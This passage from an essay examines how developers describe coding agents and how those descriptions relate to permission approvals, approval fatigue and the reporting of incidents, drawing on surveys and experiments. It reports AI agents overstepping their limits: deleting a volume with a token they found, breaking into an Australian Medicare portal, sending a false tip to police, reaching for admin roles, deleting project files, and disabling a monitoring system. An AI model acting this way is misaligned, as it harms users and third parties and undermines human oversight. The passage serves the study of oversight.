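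A longer description would satisfy most people on both sides, though it would make a poor headline: "The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a volume, and the provider's system let it." This describes what the agent did without guessing at its feelings, and it includes the provider's role in allowing the deletion.

### Few dogs, many liars

These accounts contain little animal language. None of the five Replit headlines in the AI Incident Database contains any. Tom's Hardware wrote of efforts to "rein in" the agent and of its "instincts", and joked that AI's "teething troubles" were showing their "sharp canines". Over a year later, Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, described safeguards that companies built to "corral" AI. As animal metaphors, "rein in" and "corral" are about as faded as "harness". Trent's "obedience"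 is closer to animal training, but people also expect obedience of children and soldiers.

Early in 2026 a programmer compared running Claude Code without permission prompts to letting an attack dog off the leash, and said this was fine as long as there wasn't a fence in the way. Someone replied that you can build the fence into the instructions. Another writer has warned against treating an agent like a golden retriever. People also commonly use words for human behaviour, such as panic, guess, lie, fib, confess and apologise. An engineer quoted by Higgins, explaining how to limit an agent's privileges, spoke of "holding its hand", as one would a child's.

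Nobody appears to have counted these words across a large sample of incident reports, so "hardly" is an impression from a few well-known cases, nearly all in English. A count of programmers' private messages might differ, since people joke more freely there.

A plausible reason for the imbalance is that coding agents can write about what they did. An agent can list the rules it broke, which a dog can't, and the more fluently it apologises, the harder it is to keep thinking of it as a pet. Journalists also naturally quote what agents write. "Panicked" and "gross incompetence" were the agents' own words before others repeated them.

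The programmer also made the attack dog comparison before anything had gone wrong, when describing what it is like to set an agent loose on a problem. The words "lied" and "confessed" came after the damage. If that pattern is general, the animal metaphor has more chance to affect how much freedom people give an agent than whom they blame for overreach.

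## Do these descriptions affect what developers allow and what they report?

Developers control an agent's freedom mainly through its permission settings, so any effect that thinking of it as a dog or an employee has on what they allow should appear there. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. The user could approve the action once or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. They could also run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, or turn the prompts off with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". Programmers call working without prompts "YOLO mode", from "you only live once".

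### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The 97% is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a user who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99% if one request in a hundred went beyond the task.

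It matters more whether people refuse the right requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, a check by a second model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers risked little, since the code wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default on most of its plans. But to match the automatic check, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

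People also hand over more control as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The extra interruptions therefore don't show that experienced users catch more overreach.

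Independent surveys also find that developers often approve agents' actions quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Given a list of actions that included running destructive commands and reading files of secrets, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. The tool frame could explain why developers who review code carefully still approve actions quickly, but professional habit alone could also explain it, because reviewing code is a long-standing practice and checking an agent's actions isn't.

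For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About half said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

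Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted how often people approved overreach. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of them outside the task. When the assistant asked about every action, people approved 40% of the overreach and took about eight seconds per prompt. They let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but let it read their private messages only 35% of the time and announce publicly that they were travelling only 21%.

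Another group first set their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Most chose "ask", and they then approved 67% of the overreach the assistant asked about. Some people in this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is slightly less reliable.

Approving an action also authorises it, so Yan's participants arguably widened the assistant's scope instead of tolerating a breach of it. We also can't tell from the experiment which participants were glad to have the airport called and which clicked without thinking.

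### Knowing the risk and taking it

Many developers approve agents' actions without close review despite knowing the danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. Yet 70% of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

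Some developers describe the danger vividly and go ahead anyway. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees spoke of "just cross[ing] my fingers", and another, who had three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them. In one report, a user had turned off delete protection so that the coding agent Cursor could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

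The programmer who compared running Claude Code without permission prompts to letting an attack dog off the leash belongs in the same group. This is a rare case of an animal metaphor applied directly to a decision about permissions, and it made the agent sound more dangerous. The option that turns off the prompts also has "dangerously" in its name, and many people use it anyway, so frightening words evidently don't deter everyone. They may still deter some people, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with the same option under a neutral name.

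### Rival explanations

Developers could be permissive for several reasons that have nothing to do with metaphors. The table lists the evidence that would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Frame | Two random groups get the same agent with different descriptions, and one group approves more overreach |
| Saved time | Approvals rise under deadlines and fall when checking becomes quicker |
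| Prompt fatigue | People catch less as a session goes on, and recover after a break |
| Product defaults | Behaviour changes when the default changes, while opinions of the agent stay the same |
| Past success | Approvals rise as an agent builds up a record without harm, and fall after a loss |

Developers often say they let agents act without approval because it saves time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also says that a user who must approve every command can't start a large task and walk away. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval was involved in 80 of their 290 reports, and concluded that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. However, people don't always know their own motives,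 and being busy is an easy reason to give a researcher.

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Its testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is therefore real, but it can't be the main problem, because testers let through about 83% even early on. They may also have refused fewer commands later because they had learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another harmless one. A break should cure fatigue but leave that expectation in place, so testing people after a break could help separate the two explanations. Anthropic reports no such test.

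The prompts themselves may be partly to blame for users' fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though many of them may just want changes. According to Anthropic figures cited in the same paper, approving commands automatically inside a sandbox removed 84% of the prompts. A company can therefore greatly reduce fatigue without changing how anybody thinks about the agent.

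Claude Code's default was restrictive until August 2026, and many users chose to loosen it. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Now that auto mode is the default on most plans, a user may let an agent work for an hour without ever having decided to, so settings are a poorer guide to attitudes than they were. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for large businesses, so comparing plans might show how strongly the default affects behavior, though the customers also differ in other ways.

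A clean record gives a user some reason to trust an agent more. But if the agent often oversteps slightly and nothing bad happens, the user may come to see overstepping as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of a space shuttle.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas should never have damaged the rings under the design, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981 and after several later ones. The shuttle had come home safely each time, so they analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and began to expect it. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan argued that the people involved had gradually changed their idea of what was normal, so each decision looked reasonable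 by their own organisation's standards. In her view, they hadn't knowingly broken rules to take a gamble.

Coding agents make many small deviations that developers could get used to. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project and found that it had also changed others in the same workspace. Another found that an agent with full permissions had created extra files and edited the README. But the interviews didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't show whether people who tolerate an edited README later tolerate something worse.

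In the accompanying survey, 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is ordinary trust. To show normalisation, researchers would need to find that people who had seen harmless overreach became more permissive than people who had seen none. Wu and colleagues' finding about awareness of incidents is consistent with normalisation, but knowing about an incident isn't the same as experiencing one that caused no harm.

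These explanations can also work together. Someone who thinks of an agent as a puppy has a ready excuse for each small trespass, which could speed up normalisation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. The survey didn't ask how developers think of agents, but this could account for part of that 28%, along with experience, the employer's rules and willingness to take risks.

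### How overreach becomes a public incident

The public hears about an agent's overreach only if someone notices it, decides to tell others and finds somewhere to publish it. Most developers would struggle to notice it, since only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users whose reaction was known had noticed the harm immediately. The share for overreach in general is almost certainly lower, because cases that nobody notices are never reported.

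Of those 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where programmers publicly record software faults. Developers who report overreach there treat it as a bug, whatever they call the agent elsewhere.

The AI Incident Database would miss most of these reports because its editors work mainly from published news, which doesn't cover a programmer losing an afternoon's work. Its entry on an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal draws on five reports. The OECD's monitor covers far more articles because it searches the news automatically, but it would miss the same kinds of incidents. Companies can disclose incidents that no outsider could have seen, but they choose what to look for, what to publish and when.

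Surveys can capture unpublished incidents if the question is clear. One vendor's survey reported that over half of UK firms have had an agent "go rogue". A manager could apply that phrase to anything from an unwanted edit to a break-in, so the figure means little without a definition, and the vendor has something to sell. Wu and colleagues found a similar share for a narrower and much less alarming event. In their survey, 51% of developers cited an agent changing more than they had requested as a reason for intervening.

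### Two late disclosures

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request to reconstruct what happened next.

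| Date in Australia | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office had heard | 92 |

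Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). More than half of the delay came before OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The team found it while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and that volume is enough to explain why it took weeks. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident and Australia didn't, so the agency couldn't repair the weakness. Tolerance is a more likely explanation for this part of the delay. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

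In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on 18 July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

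Whether the false tip was overreach depends on what the instruction implied. Filling in a form was arguably the job, but a person with the same instruction would have known not to send invented evidence to the police. The recipients of the tip and the email were unlikely to work out on their own that an AI agent was responsible, so disclosure depended on the companies. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company delayed disclosure because of how it thought of its agent.

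### What pilots get for owning up

Aviation handles accidents and near misses separately. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. For near misses and smaller errors, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

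The scheme followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

NASA runs the scheme because it can't punish anyone, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives fines and licence suspensions. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules recently may not get it.

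By these standards, the Medicare breach counts as an accident, which a company should be required to report by a deadline. The confidential scheme better suits what ordinary developers see, such as a deletion they refused just in time. Anthropic has published a few of its near misses. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

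A developer who lost a client's files after switching off an agent's permission prompts has much the same reason as a pilot not to report the mistake, since both could be punished for it. Programmers have no licence to protect, so their employers would have to promise not to punish them. Someone other than the agent's maker would also need to receive the reports. Otherwise, users of one company's agent might never learn what users of another's had discovered.

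If fear of blame stops people from reporting problems, describing an agent as an employee might make them check its work less but report more, because "the agent did it" is less embarrassing to admit than "I used the tool badly". This is a guess, and the effect would be weaker under a reporting scheme without punishment, because people who think of the agent as a tool would have less to fear.

### The missing comparison

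No published study appears to link how developers think of an agent to what they allow or report. Wu and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues measured how people handle permissions, but didn't compare descriptions of agents as pets, tools, employees or children. Wiles and colleagues did compare labels, but their participants were managers checking documents.

Yan's simulated day could test this directly if randomly assigned groups saw the same 18 actions with different introductions. If 40% of people approve a given act of overreach, detecting a rise to 45% would take about 1,500 people per group if each made one decision, and fewer if each made several. An agent's developer could run a larger version by varying the welcome message that real users see and comparing which requests they approve.

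Reporting is harder to study in real use, because researchers would need to know about overreach that people didn't report. A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers would plant the overreach themselves. They would then ask people to write a handover note for a colleague and count how much of the overreach they mentioned.
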